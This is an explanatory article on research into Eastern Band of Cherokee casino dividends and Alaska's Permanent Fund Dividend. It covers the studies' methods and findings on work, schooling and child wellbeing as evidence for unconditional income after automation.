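# What tribal dividend and resource payment studies predict about unconditional income after automation

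## What are tribal and resource dividends?

A tribal or resource dividend is an equal, regular cash payment that a government makes to every member of a group from income the group owns jointly, with no work or means test. Recipients can spend the money as they like. Some American Indian tribes pay dividends from casino profits, and Alaska pays its residents one from an investment fund that the state built with oil money.

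Much of the research covers two programmes. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, has shared casino profits among its members since the mid-1990s, and researchers happened to be following local children already when the payments began. Alaska has paid its Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD) to most of the state's residents every year since 1982. People who were small children when these payments began are now well into adulthood, so researchers can study the effects of payments that continued throughout childhood, whereas most cash experiments last only a few years.

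### How a casino dividend works

Tribes govern their own reservations, and tribal casinos grew out of a dispute over how far that power goes. In the 1980s some tribes, mainly in California and Florida, ran bingo and card games, and state governments tried to limit their hours, stakes and jackpots. The dispute reached the US Supreme Court in 1987. *Place Based Economic Development and Tribal Casinos* (Akee, Jones and Simeonova, 2025) summarizes the Court's ruling as holding that a state that permits any gaming within its borders cannot regulate gaming on tribal land. Congress responded with the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988, which lets a tribe run a full casino, with slot machines and house-banked card games, once it has signed an agreement with the state, called a compact. Tribal gaming took in more than $40 billion in 2023, and tribes pay out only part of what remains after costs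 as dividends.

The Act generally requires the tribe itself to own the gaming business, and it restricts what the tribe may do with the net revenue. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Tribal gaming ordinances* (2010), lists five permitted uses:

- tribal government operations or programmes
- the general welfare of the tribe and its members
- tribal economic development
- donations to charity
- help with the costs of local government agencies

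A clause separate from the list of five uses lets a tribe pay casino dividends to its members, which the law calls "per capita payments", under certain conditions. The tribe must write a plan that allocates its revenue among the five uses, and the Secretary of the Interior must approve the plan as adequate, particularly for tribal government and economic development. The tribe must protect the shares of children and legally incompetent adults, and parents or guardians can receive only as much of that money as the child's or adult's health, education or welfare requires. The payments are subject to federal income tax, and the tribe must tell its members so.

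Tribes are not required to pay anything, as the Bureau of Indian Affairs (2000) noted when it announced detailed rules for these plans, and many do not. Akee and colleagues count nearly 600 census tracts on tribal land that had a casino in 2019, up from almost none in 1989. In about half of them, the tribe had applied to distribute cash. The tribes that pay are those that chose to and could afford it, which complicates any comparison with the rest.

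The amounts differ enormously. The council of the Warm Springs tribes in Oregon authorized $25 a month ($300 a year) for each eligible member in 2026, according to the tribal newspaper Spilyay Tymoo (2026). The money comes from tribal funds, which may not all be casino money. In 2007, the Oneida Nation of Wisconsin won federal approval for a single distribution of $88 million, with $10,000 for each member over 62 and $5,000 for each younger member (*BIA approves Oneida Nation $88M per capita*, 2007). This doesn't meet the strict definition of a dividend because it was a single payment and varied by age, but the same law governs it. At least one small tribe with a casino near a large city has paid each adult about a million dollars a year.

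### The Eastern Band's payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians (EBCI) is usually said to have begun paying its members in 1996, but *Eastern Cherokee per capita payouts up 12 percent* (2006), from the news site Indianz.com, reports that the first payment was $575, in 1995. Every enrolled adult receives the same sum each June 1 and December 1, according to *Per Capita Information*, the tribal government's page for members. Enrolment is the only test. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) notes that the tribe pays members whether or not they work, are married, have young children or live on the reservation.

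Each child has a share too, but the tribe banks it until the child turns 18. In the years that Akee and colleagues studied, parents therefore received money only for their own membership, and a household with three children received no more than a childless one with the same number of enrolled adults.

The money available to members at 18 is not fully unconditional. Under the rules in EBCI (2026), a member who wants money from the trust at 18 or 19 must have a high school diploma or an accepted equivalent and must have completed an online course in personal finance. This gives teenagers a financial reason to finish school, so results on graduation may reflect that incentive as well as any effect of the parents' dividend on the home. Members used to draw on the trust at 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25. Since April 2026 they can apply once every calendar year or leave the money in the trust until they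 are 65. The balances can be large, and the tribe has set $60,000 as the most a member can ordinarily withdraw tax-free in 2026.

The tax treatment has also changed. Members owed federal income tax on their payments throughout the years covered by the childhood research. In April 2023 the tribe introduced GenWell, a general welfare programme that pays enrolled members the equivalent amount tax-free. They can also take up to $800 a month as an advance, which the tribe deducts from the June and December payments (EBCI, 2023). In 2026 the tribe added a second, smaller payment. *Growing and growing* (McKie B.P., 2026) reported that the tribal council had approved a yearly distribution from the tribe's cannabis business, with the first payment set for April 20.

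Papers on the Eastern Band give several different amounts, which mostly measure different things. The figure of about $3,500 a year is a household estimate that Akee and colleagues derived from the Great Smoky Mountains Study, which began following 1,420 children in the region in 1993. The study recorded each family's total income in bands of $5,000 and did not list tribal payments separately, so the researchers estimated how much total income rose in eligible households. American Indian households in the sample had averaged $22,781 before the casino, so the rise was about 15.4 percent. For comparison, cash welfare for a single parent with two children in North Carolina was then $272 a month, or $3,264 a year.

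Other work on the same families uses a rounder figure of $4,000 per household. Conner and Taggart also report $4,000, but for a different measure. Their comparison of census data across many reservations, reviewed by Akee, Jones and Simeonova, found that American Indian income per person rose by $4,000 (in 2000 dollars) where a tribe opened a casino and also paid a dividend. That increase includes wages and all other income, and it is not specific to the Eastern Band.

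The higher figures, of $5,000 and up, are per member and come from later years. Indianz.com reported a payment of $4,699 to every member on December 1, 2006. This was one of two payments that year, so the annual total was presumably much higher. But the report also says that the casino made $155 million a year and that members received half, which would give each of 13,500 people only about $5,700 for the year. The 2012 total is more certain. Each member received slightly more than $7,000, including $3,785 in June, according to *Eastern Cherokee gaming per capita payment was about $7K* (2012). A couple who were both enrolled would have received over $14,000. The families in the childhood studies received much smaller dividends than their children did as adults.

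### Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling leases on the North Slope, and the state spent it. By 1975 a legislator, Terry Gardiner, was writing to newspapers that people all over the state wanted to know what had happened to the money. In response, voters in 1976 approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar receipts into a permanent fund. *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend* (Lester, 2025) reports that it passed by over thirty points. The state may invest the principal but may not spend it, and the legislature may appropriate the investment income. *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (Persily, 2026) reproduces the ballot summary, which does not mention a dividend.

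Alaska created its dividend by law in 1980 and planned to pay each resident at least $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, two lawyers who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and the US Supreme Court struck the scheme down because it treated newer residents worse without a legitimate reason. The state switched to equal shares and sent the first cheques, for $1,000 each, in 1982. Persily calls that amount arbitrary.

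From 1983 to 2015 the state followed a formula in statute. It takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, sets aside half of the result, and divides that by the number of eligible residents. Leaving out some small deductions:

dividend = (0.5 × 0.21 × net income of the last five years) ÷ eligible residents

The formula uses five years of income, so the total for dividends is a little over half of an average year's income, and one bad year in the markets lowers the dividend without eliminating it. Under the formula, the 2016 total would have been $1.362 billion, or $2,052 per person. The governor vetoed half, residents got $1,022 each, and elected officials have set the amount every year since.

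The state now pays far less than the formula provides. In 2025 it paid $1,000, while Fortune (2025) put the formula's result at about $3,800. Sabbatini, in the *Juneau Independent*, calls that payment the lowest since 1982 after inflation. The latest payment is $1,200, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). It includes another $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy relief payment, added after the war with Iran raised oil prices and, with them, the state's revenue. More than 600,000 of roughly 740,000 residents receive the dividend. Parents receive their children's payments immediately, unlike in the Eastern Band, so a family of four gets $4,800.

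The fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to audited figures from APFC, the corporation that manages it, after earning 12.42 percent over the year. That is about $124,000 for every Alaskan. The state has committed $4.0 billion of it for spending in the 2027 fiscal year, and most of that pays for government. If Alaska paid out the entire $4.0 billion as dividends, each resident would get around $5,400. Alaska has few people and has saved oil money for half a century, but the fund still could not support them.

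### The economic terms

An income effect is the change in behaviour caused by having more money while wages stay the same. For example, a hotel worker might drop her Saturday shift because the dividend covers her car loan. Dividends are useful for studying income effects because they are the same at any level of earnings. Many American benefits depend on earnings, so a family that receives more also faces a different reward for working, and it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the changed reward. Akee and colleagues raise this problem with research on tax credits.

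Supplement income is a payment added to wages, such as $1,200 on top of a teacher's salary. Replacement income is a payment large enough to live on without wages, such as one that covers a family's rent, food and heating all year. Findings about supplement income do not necessarily apply to replacement income, because someone who receives an extra $1,200 may work only a few hours less, or the same hours as before, while someone who receives $60,000 can decide whether to have a job at all.

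A general equilibrium effect is a change in prices, wages or jobs that appears only when many people are paid at once. For example, landlords in a town might raise rents because every tenant has just received a dividend. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across a large city will miss this effect. Alaska pays nearly everyone, so its data include the effect, though it is hard to separate from everything else that happens in the state.

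### Why the cases come up in discussions of AI

Paying people whether or not they work is an old proposal, and the prospect of machines doing most jobs is a new argument for it. Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination largely on the threat of automation, proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month and called it the Freedom Dividend. Anyone proposing this needs evidence of what people do with steady money they did not earn, and the tribes and Alaska have decades of it. The dividends also resemble such proposals in their funding. They come from property, such as a casino or an investment fund, whose owners draw income whether or not they work there. If AI moved most income from workers to the owners of machines, some form of shared ownership would be an obvious way to pay everyone else.

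Accounts differ on how closely Alaska's dividend resembles a basic income. Lester calls it the only functional universal basic income system in the world. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, argues that it is fundamentally different from a basic income and attributes its success to the institutions that control the oil money. The payment is far smaller than what most people mean by an income.

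"After automation" here means a hypothetical economy in which AI and robots make most human labour unnecessary. No country had such an economy in December 2026, and most working-age adults still lived mainly on wages. The dividend studies also took place in wage economies. The Eastern Band's members and their neighbours could look for jobs, and the casino's customers mostly gambled with money that someone had earned.

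The table shows the size of the payments in the main examples. Where no good local income figure is available, it compares the payment with a year of full-time pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour ($15,080).

| Payer | Source of money | Yearly amount | Share of a typical income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Band, late 1990s | Casino profits | About $3,500 per household | 15% of average household income before the casino |
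| Eastern Band, 2012 | Casino profits | Just over $7,000 per member | 46% of a minimum-wage year |
| Warm Springs, 2026 | Tribal funds | $300 per member | 2% of a minimum-wage year |
| Alaska, 2026 | Invested oil revenue, plus a $200 energy payment | $1,200 per resident | 8% of a minimum-wage year; under 2% of the state's average income per person |

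## How do researchers isolate the effect of the money?

Families with more money differ from poorer ones in many other ways. The parents may have more schooling, better health or steadier work, and any of these could explain why their children do well. Comparing rich and poor households therefore reveals little about what would happen if the poor ones started receiving a cheque. Researchers look instead for a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control gives money to some people and not to comparable others. They cannot observe how the recipients would have fared without the money, so each study estimates this using a stand-in for the recipients. Most disputes about the dividend research are about whether the stand-in is a good one.

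### Following the same children before and after

The Great Smoky Mountains Study began in 1993 as a survey of children's mental health in 11 counties of western North Carolina, unrelated to cash payments. The researchers identified 450 American Indian children of the right ages, and about 350 joined. They drew another 1,070 children from the area's schools (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022, *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*). They recruited extra children at high risk of psychological problems and use statistical weights to correct for this.

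The children were 9, 11 or 13 when the study began. Interviewers questioned each child and a parent separately every year until the child was 16. After that they interviewed only the participants themselves, most recently at age 30. The casino opened in the year of the fourth round of interviews, and the payments followed. The researchers therefore had information about each family from before anyone received a dividend.

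Researchers mainly compare eligible children with their neighbours, before and after the payments began. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The table shows how it works, using invented figures for the average number of behavioural symptoms per child.

| Invented example | Before payments | After payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible children | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Other children | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

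estimated effect = (4.5 − 6.0) − (3.5 − 4.0) = −1.0 symptom

To estimate the dividend's effect, researchers subtract the change among children without a dividend from the change among eligible children. Eligible children's symptoms fall by 1.5, but the other children's also fall by 0.5 as they grow up, which leaves a fall of 1.0 for the dividend. Comparing the groups only in the "after" column would wrongly suggest that the dividend did harm, because eligible children still have more symptoms. The two groups can start at different levels, as they did in North Carolina, where American Indian households had about $13,000 a year less than the rest of the sample. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the dividend. If a new clinic on the reservation had removed 0.6 of a symptom in the same years, the calculation would still give 1.0, but only 0.4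 of that would be due to the money.

The researchers also compare the youngest children with the oldest. Children who were 9 in 1993 lived at home for about six years of payments before turning 18, compared with about two years for those who were 13. If money in childhood matters, the youngest should benefit most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at age 16 the youngest eligible children have 0.8 fewer symptoms than the oldest eligible children had at that age. If the same gap among their neighbours is 0.1, the extra years of payments reduced symptoms by an estimated 0.7.

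Papers differ in how they count the years that a child's family received payments. Copeland and colleagues count to age 18, which gives six, four and two years for the youngest, middle and oldest age groups. In their paper on personality and behaviour, Akee and colleagues count four, two and zero, because interviews with parents stopped when the child was 16, before the oldest group's families had received any payments.

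Akee and colleagues checked whether the two groups were on similar paths before the casino opened, and found no significant difference in trends over the first three rounds of interviews. They also ran placebo tests, in which they treated children who had not received payments as if they had. For example, they counted the younger American Indian children as recipients at ages 12 and 13, before the money started. Nearly all of the effects estimated in these tests were statistically insignificant.

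Copeland and colleagues also estimated how much money each family received. Each enrolled parent receives a dividend, so the researchers multiplied the years of payments by the number of American Indian parents in the home, which gives a score from 0 to 12. They assumed $5,000 per parent per year, so a score of 12 means $60,000 over a childhood. The $5,000 figure is probably too high for the early years, when the average was about $3,500 per household, according to Akee and colleagues. The score is therefore more useful for ranking families than for calculating an effect per dollar.

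### Casino jobs, tribal services and race

The dividend arrived together with a casino, so children might have done better because their parents found work rather than because of the money. In a review of research on tribal gaming, Akee and colleagues cite an estimate that employment on tribal land rises by 26 percent after a casino opens.

In the personality study, Akee and colleagues used the parents' interviews to test whether casino jobs could explain the results. They found no significant change in whether parents worked, or in whether they worked full or part time, and the estimates were small. The effects on children were also similar on and off the reservation for four of the five outcomes, even though families living further away presumably had less to gain from a local employer. Neighbours could also apply for casino jobs. In a survey of tribes in Washington State, 81 percent of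 gaming employees were not American Indian. Where that happens, the comparison group gets some of the benefit of the jobs, and subtracting that group's change removes that part from the estimated effect of the payments.

This is a fairly good answer, but it doesn't account for raises from changing jobs. The study recorded only total household income, so if a mother left a badly paid full-time job for a better-paid one at the casino, she would show no change in employment, and her raise would look like part of the dividend.

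The problem is worse for some of the earliest findings. The *Annual Research Review* of cash programmes and young people's mental health describes a 2003 analysis by Costello and colleagues, who found that psychiatric symptoms fell among American Indian children whose families rose out of poverty after the casino opened, but stayed high among those whose families remained poor. Both groups were eligible for the payments, so this comparison does not isolate the dividend. One family may have crossed the poverty line because a parent also found a job, or because it had two enrolled adults instead of one.

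Tribal services are another possible explanation. About half of the casino's proceeds went to community investments, which could include health care, education and housing. Akee and colleagues reply that the tribe's new programmes came only in the early 2000s, after the youngest children had turned 16. They also found no new federal funding for the tribe in those years. This makes services an unlikely explanation for the results on adolescents, but it is weaker evidence about the results at 25 and 30, because by then the expanded services had been in place for years and participants had been collecting their own dividends.

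Copeland and colleagues argue that adult payments cannot explain why American Indian participants with more years of dividends in childhood did better, because all of them had the same access to payments as adults. This argument is persuasive about adult payments but weaker at ruling out effects of the casino itself. A child who spent six years in a home with a dividend also spent six years near a new casino, with whatever jobs and optimism it brought. Comparing children by their number of American Indian parents avoids this problem, because two families on the same street can receive different amounts. But Copeland and colleagues acknowledge that this number is correlated with the number of parents in the home, and having two parents at home may help a child regardless of money.

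Eligibility also coincides with being American Indian, so anything else that changed for only one of the groups would distort the results. Copeland and colleagues raise the possibility that the casino economy shielded tribal members from the rise in drug deaths, suicide and despair in nearby parts of Appalachia. In that case, some of the gap between the groups in adulthood would come from the neighbours doing worse. Their main dose calculations do not remove this concern, because they assign every child outside the tribe a dose of zero. They also ran a cleaner test that compares only the American Indian age groups with one another, but each group has only about 100 people.

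The small numbers matter because several papers use this one sample. *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known result, that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households added a year to their children's education by age 21. That paper and the later ones on personality and adult health all draw on the same 350 or so American Indian children, from one tribe with one casino, so they don't independently confirm one another. In 1990 the Eastern Band had similar income and home ownership to other American Indians and rural African Americans, which gives some reason to think the results could apply elsewhere. Akee and colleagues still call for more research before the findings are extended to other groups.

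### Comparing many reservations

Studying many tribes avoids relying on the results from one. It also lets researchers separate the effect of dividends from that of casinos, because many tribes have a casino but pay no dividend. If life improves more where the tribe also pays a dividend, the extra improvement may be due to the money.

Early studies compared census figures for reservations with and without casinos, but a reservation could look richer simply because richer people had moved in. In their review, Akee and colleagues cite a finding that populations on tribal land grew by 12 percent after a casino opened, mostly because working-age adults arrived. *Tribal Casinos and Identifying Who Moves to Opportunity* (2024) examines this migration directly by following tribal members who lived away from reservations in 1989. The review reports that both casinos and dividends drew working-age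 people back.

Linked records solve much of this. The US Census Bureau can connect a person's tax returns to their census answers across decades, so researchers can fix where everyone lived before the casinos and follow them wherever they go. Simeonova, Akee and Jones (2021), in *Gaming Opportunities*, did this with people who filed taxes from reservations in 1989. Akee, Jones and Simeonova, in *Tribal Casinos, Economic Wellbeing, and Intergenerational Mobility*, present preliminary results for about 1.5 million people who lived on or next to tribal land that year, some 100,000 of them American Indian. In simplified form, they estimate:

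outcome = a × casino + b × dividend + c × (casino × American Indian) + d × (dividend × American Indian) + fixed traits of the person + effects of the year

"Casino" switches from 0 to 1 when a casino opens nearby, and "dividend" does the same when the tribe applies to pay one. Since only tribes with casinos can pay casino dividends, b and d measure changes beyond those that come with the casino. The term d is the extra change for American Indians, most of whom the researchers assume belong to the local tribe. Comparing each person's outcomes with their own earlier ones removes any permanent difference between tribes, such as distance from a city.

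The estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. American Indians' incomes rose relative to their neighbours' by about 15 percent when a casino opened and by about another 15 percent with a dividend. When the researchers compared American Indians only with one another, the casino effect almost disappeared and the dividend effect fell to about 8 percent. The larger figures may be partly because American Indian incomes were generally catching up in those decades, which would have happened without any casino.

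The records also have gaps. The researchers know when a tribe applied for permission to pay but not when it first paid, and some tribes may have applied and never paid. Counting those tribes as payers would usually make the estimated effect too small. Tribes generally keep the size of their payments secret, so researchers can't calculate an effect per dollar. The records also leave out people who filed no tax return in 1989, who probably include many of the poorest.

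The hardest problem is that tribes choose whether to pay dividends. Akee and colleagues point out that once a tribe has decided to open a casino, the opening date depends on negotiations with the state, which the tribe cannot predict. This supports comparing earlier and later casinos, but it doesn't apply to the dividend, because the tribe's own government decides on that, typically about a year and a half after opening. A thriving casino makes a tribe more likely to have money to distribute and also brings more jobs. Tribes that do not pay dividends can spend the same profits on clinics or schools, so comparing them with tribes that do is partly a comparison of two ways of using the money.

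Results for people who receive no dividend offer a partial check on whether the estimates reflect the payments themselves. In the tax records, neighbours' incomes barely changed when a tribe introduced a dividend, which suggests that they do. The results on deaths are less reassuring. *Economic Development, Unearned Income and Mortality* (Akee and Simeonova, 2024) used the same approach with records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and assigned everyone to their 1999 address. It found lower mortality among residents of every race in places with dividends, though only enrolled members receive the money. Recipients' spending might have helped their neighbours, but the tribes that pay may also be in places where health was improving anyway.

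### A stand-in for Alaska

Alaska pays almost everyone, so no group of unpaid Alaskans exists to compare with the rest. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the whole state with a blend of other states, known as a synthetic control. They chose the blend so that it resembled Alaska from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend, in employment, age, education, industry and the share of women. Each state gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. For employment, the blend consists of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. The estimated effect in each later year is the gap between the real state and the blend:

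effect = Alaska's rate − (w₁ × Utah's rate + w₂ × Wyoming's rate + …)

Before the dividend began, the employment rate was 63.9 percent in both Alaska and its stand-in. Jones and Marinescu then averaged the difference between the two rates from 1982 to 2014.

Any state will eventually diverge from its blend of other states, so the researchers needed to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. They repeated the calculation for all 50 states and the District of Columbia, pretending that a dividend had begun in each year from 1978 to 2013, which gave 1,836 results. Alaska's actual gap means little if many of the false gaps are as large, and for employment, 94 percent of them were larger.

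The method is reliable only for outcomes where the blend fits well. The match was fairly good for employment and part-time work, but for hourly earnings it was among the worst 2 percent, and Jones and Marinescu put little trust in their results for that outcome. Even the employment estimate is imprecise. It is almost exactly zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so the study could miss a moderate loss of jobs.

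Alaska's economy was also changing in other ways when the dividend began in 1982. The Trans-Alaska Pipeline had opened only five years earlier, and in 1980 the state had used its new oil wealth to abolish an income tax with rates of up to 14.5 percent. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, argue that these events make it hard to attribute long-run trends to the dividend. The end of the tax is a particular problem because it increased the incentive to work just before the dividend reduced it.

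When Jones and Marinescu chose a blend that also matched Alaska's dependence on oil, the estimated effect on employment became more positive. They also tested for a jump in employment after the tax repeal and found none, though they had only about two years of data between the repeal and the first dividend. Adjusting for people moving to Alaska made little difference. These checks support the conclusion that the dividend did not cause a large fall in employment. Their other main finding, a rise in part-time work, is less certain. It shrinks and loses statistical significance when they use the same blend for both outcomes, and it is close to zero when they compare Alaska with Washington State alone.

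### The months after the payment

Bibler and colleagues avoid the events of the early 1980s by using only data from 1994 to 2017. Most Alaskans receive the dividend in early October, a date the state chose for administrative reasons, so the researchers can compare the months just after the payment with the months just before. Other researchers compare days instead of months for outcomes such as crime, which can change from one day to the next.

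Alaska's seasonal swings in employment make the dividend's effect hard to isolate. Employment there is about 15 percent higher in July and August than in January, compared with less than 5 percent in the average state. Work declines every autumn whether or not anyone receives a cheque, and no other state has swings large enough to serve as a comparison. Bibler and colleagues therefore test whether the change in work from summer to autumn within Alaska is different in years when the dividend is large. The dividend's size depends mostly on the fund's investment returns, so it has little to do with how Alaska's economy is doing that autumn. Small-dividend years did have slightly higher unemployment and oil prices, and the researchers adjust for both.

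Bibler and colleagues also checked April to August, before the dividend was paid, and found no clear relationship between its size and how much people worked, which supports the design. One limitation is that the survey does not record what each household received, so they use the amount per person. Feinberg and Kuehn had earlier estimated each family's total instead. Bibler and colleagues object that this mostly compares large families with small ones, and that family size is itself related to how much people work.

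The more basic limitation is that the timing design measures only short-run responses. Alaskans know that a dividend comes every year, so someone who plans ahead can adjust to it permanently. For example, a worker might have cut her week from 40 hours to 38 when the dividends began, and then dropped to 37 for two months after an unusually large one. The timing design would detect the one-hour drop but miss the earlier two-hour cut, which is present in every month of the data and cancels out when researchers subtract summer hours from autumn hours. The two-hour cut matters more for predicting the effect of a permanent income. A synthetic control would include it in principle, but a change that small is hard to detect when comparing one state with a blend of others.

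## Do children do better when their families receive a dividend?

The best-known finding about tribal dividends comes from Akee and colleagues, who reported an extra year of education for children in the poorest households. Their estimate compares children who had six years of payments at home with children who had two. The extra year of education is therefore associated with four more annual payments of $4,000, or roughly $16,000 in total, rather than a single payment.

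### Staying in school

The gain in schooling was concentrated among children whose families had been below the federal poverty line at some point in the three years before the casino opened. Akee and colleagues estimated it at 1.1 years for these children in the 2008 draft of their paper. The estimate for the whole sample was about a third as large and not statistically significant, and children whose families had not been poor showed no significant gain.

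Four more years of payments also raised a child's chance of finishing high school by age 19 by almost 15 percentage points in the whole sample. The effect was larger among previously poor children, and there was no significant effect among the rest. Attendance rose in both groups. Once payments began, eligible children attended school almost two and a half more days per quarter, with an increase of nearly four days for previously poor children and a smaller increase for the others. When the researchers tested a false start date two years before the real one, they found no rise in attendance.

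The difference by poverty is somewhat uncertain because dividing age groups of about 100 American Indian children leaves only a few dozen in each subgroup. A statistically significant result for poor families and an insignificant one for the others also doesn't prove that the two groups responded differently, since the second estimate could simply be too imprecise. It is still plausible that the same sum helps poorer families more.

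The children's own trust money could instead explain the schooling results, because it gave teenagers a reason to graduate whatever effect their parents' dividend had at home. In those years, members could start receiving the money at 18 if they had finished high school, but otherwise had to wait until 21. Akee and colleagues acknowledge that their graduation results are closer to those of a conditional cash programme, which pays families only if they meet a condition such as sending their children to school.

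Comparing age groups controls for only part of this incentive. The oldest children turned 18 in about 1998, after payments had begun, so they faced the same rule as the youngest. But the youngest had about six years of payments saved by 18, compared with about two for the oldest. The youngest therefore had a larger reward for graduating and had known about it for longer. Because the incentive grew along with the years of parental dividends, comparing age groups cannot fully separate their effects.

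Comparing families by which parent received the dividend gives better evidence. Children got more schooling when their mothers received it, but Akee and colleagues found no noticeable effect when their fathers did. The trust rule didn't depend on which parent was enrolled, so it doesn't easily explain this difference, though the groups are again small. The rule's incentive probably accounts for some of the rise in on-time graduation. It may also account for some of the extra year of schooling, since a teenager who stays for a diploma instead of leaving at 16 can gain two years.

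The difference in education remained at age 25. In their 2018 paper on personality and behaviour, Akee and colleagues compare the youngest and oldest groups, subtract the same difference among their neighbours, and get 0.49 of a year of education for the whole sample. This figure comes from raw averages, not adjusted for family background.

### Behaviour and personality

The high-school rule does not affect the results on behaviour in the same way, because the researchers measured behaviour only up to age 16, two years before anyone could collect trust money. Akee and colleagues counted symptoms of behavioural and emotional disorders from interviews with the child and a parent. They also used the parent's answers to score three personality traits: conscientiousness (the tendency to be organized and responsible), agreeableness (the tendency to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency towards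 emotional instability and distress).

The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely children's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations moves a child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The second column of results adjusts for each child's permanent characteristics.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Adjusted for each child's permanent traits | Examples of what the questions covered |
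|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural symptoms | −0.23 | −0.18 | Fighting, stealing, truancy |
| Emotional symptoms | −0.37 | −0.31 | Worry, poor sleep, hopelessness |
| Conscientiousness | +0.21 | +0.16 | Less lying, impulsiveness and rule-breaking |
| Agreeableness | +0.27 | +0.21 | Fewer arguments, less bullying and temper |
| Neuroticism | +0.26 | +0.21 | Feeling unloved, inferior or helpless |

These effects are sizeable for a payment that came with no services or parenting advice. They grew over time, as the payments did. Behavioural symptoms were 0.14 of a standard deviation lower in the first year of payments and 0.50 lower in the fourth.

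The five outcomes overlap, however, so the table contains fewer independent findings than rows. For example, a child who often loses his temper scores worse on both agreeableness and behavioural symptoms, and several other questions also count towards more than one outcome.

The rise in neuroticism is also puzzling. The score is based on feeling unloved, helpless and depressed, yet emotional symptoms, which include anxiety and depression, fell. Akee and colleagues decline to call the increase good or bad. Among the children's non-Indian neighbours, higher neuroticism at 16 went with more education at 25, so the score may partly measure something other than distress. This uncertainty is a reason not to treat these personality scores as precise.

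Parents who felt better might have described their children more kindly, which would look like an improvement even if the children had not changed. This could explain the better personality scores, since only parents supplied the answers. It is less likely to explain the fall in emotional symptoms, which was larger in the children's own reports (0.34) than in their parents' (0.26). For behaviour, parents reported a clear improvement, but the improvement in the children's own reports was smaller and not statistically significant.

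Gains were largest for children who started with more symptoms or weaker personality traits. When Akee and colleagues adjusted for each child's permanent characteristics, emotional symptoms fell by 0.07 among children who had started with few of them, and the fall was 0.26 larger among those who had started with more. Conscientiousness rose by 0.04 of a point on the researchers' scale among children who had started high, and the rise was 0.33 larger among those who had started low.

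Some of the extra gain for struggling children may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to improve on their own. A child interviewed during a terrible year will probably score better later, with or without a dividend. The researchers' model adjusts for a bad start, but apparently not for the improvement that normally follows one.

The schooling gains appeared mainly in previously poor families. Emotional symptoms also fell more among previously poor children (0.50, against 0.22 for the others), but behavioural symptoms fell more among children who had not been poor (0.31, against 0.17). If these results are right, a dividend can help troubled children even when their families are not poor.

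Akee and colleagues also estimated how much of the later difference in schooling these changes could explain. They took the relationship between conscientiousness at 16 and education at 25 among the non-Indian neighbours and applied it to the youngest American Indian group. The rise in conscientiousness corresponded to 0.13 of a year of education, or about 28 percent of the difference at age 25, but only about 6 percent of the difference in full-time employment. The researchers stress that these are correlations. Most of both differences remains unexplained.

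### What changed at home

The family stress model, a theory from psychology, fits these results. In this model, money worries make parents anxious and irritable, so they quarrel with each other and with their children, and the children's behaviour suffers. A regular payment could help by reducing the worry. For example, if the car breaks down in November, parents who expect a dividend on December 1 can have it fixed without fighting over which bill to skip.

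The interviews support several steps in this account. The share of parents who described their relationship with the other parent as poor averaged 32 percent across the whole study, and it fell by an estimated 16 percentage points after payments began. Children said they enjoyed more of their time with their mothers. Parents reported supervising their children more closely, although the average score was already 1.94 out of 2. They also reported about six fewer arguments with the child over three months, but the sample average was only 5.6, so the exact size of the estimate is hard to believe.

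Evidence on the parents' own mental health is more limited, because the study recorded only whether either parent had ever sought treatment from a mental health professional. This became less common relative to the neighbours over the years of payments, but Akee and colleagues cannot tell whether parents felt better or avoided treatment.

The study also doesn't prove that better family relationships caused the children's improvement, because the two happened at about the same time. The family stress model, in which parents become calmer and so help their children, is a reasonable explanation, but a child who stops fighting and skipping school also makes for a calmer home. Arguments with parents also count towards the agreeableness score, so fewer arguments cannot be independent evidence of why agreeableness rose.

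Akee and colleagues found less support for the idea that parents used the money to work less and spend more time with their children. Mothers' participation in the labour force changed by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of 10, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible. The 2008 draft contains some evidence that mothers moved towards full-time work, perhaps because they could afford childcare. Marriage rates did not change detectably, so the better relationships were mostly within existing couples.

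Nobody recorded what the families bought. The dividend came to about $1,250 per child per year, with an average of 2.8 dependent children per household. Families could have spent some of it on food, a quieter flat or a computer for homework, and any of these might have helped the children even if their parents were no less stressed.

### Babies, young children and body weight

The Eastern Band research began with nine-year-olds, but Alaska offers evidence on babies. In *Money Transfer and Birth Weight*, Chung, Ha and Kim estimated that an extra $1,000 in dividends raised average birth weight by about 18 grams, only around half a percent of a typical baby's weight. The more important effect was a fall of about 14 percent in the share of babies born below 2,500 grams, who face greater health risks.

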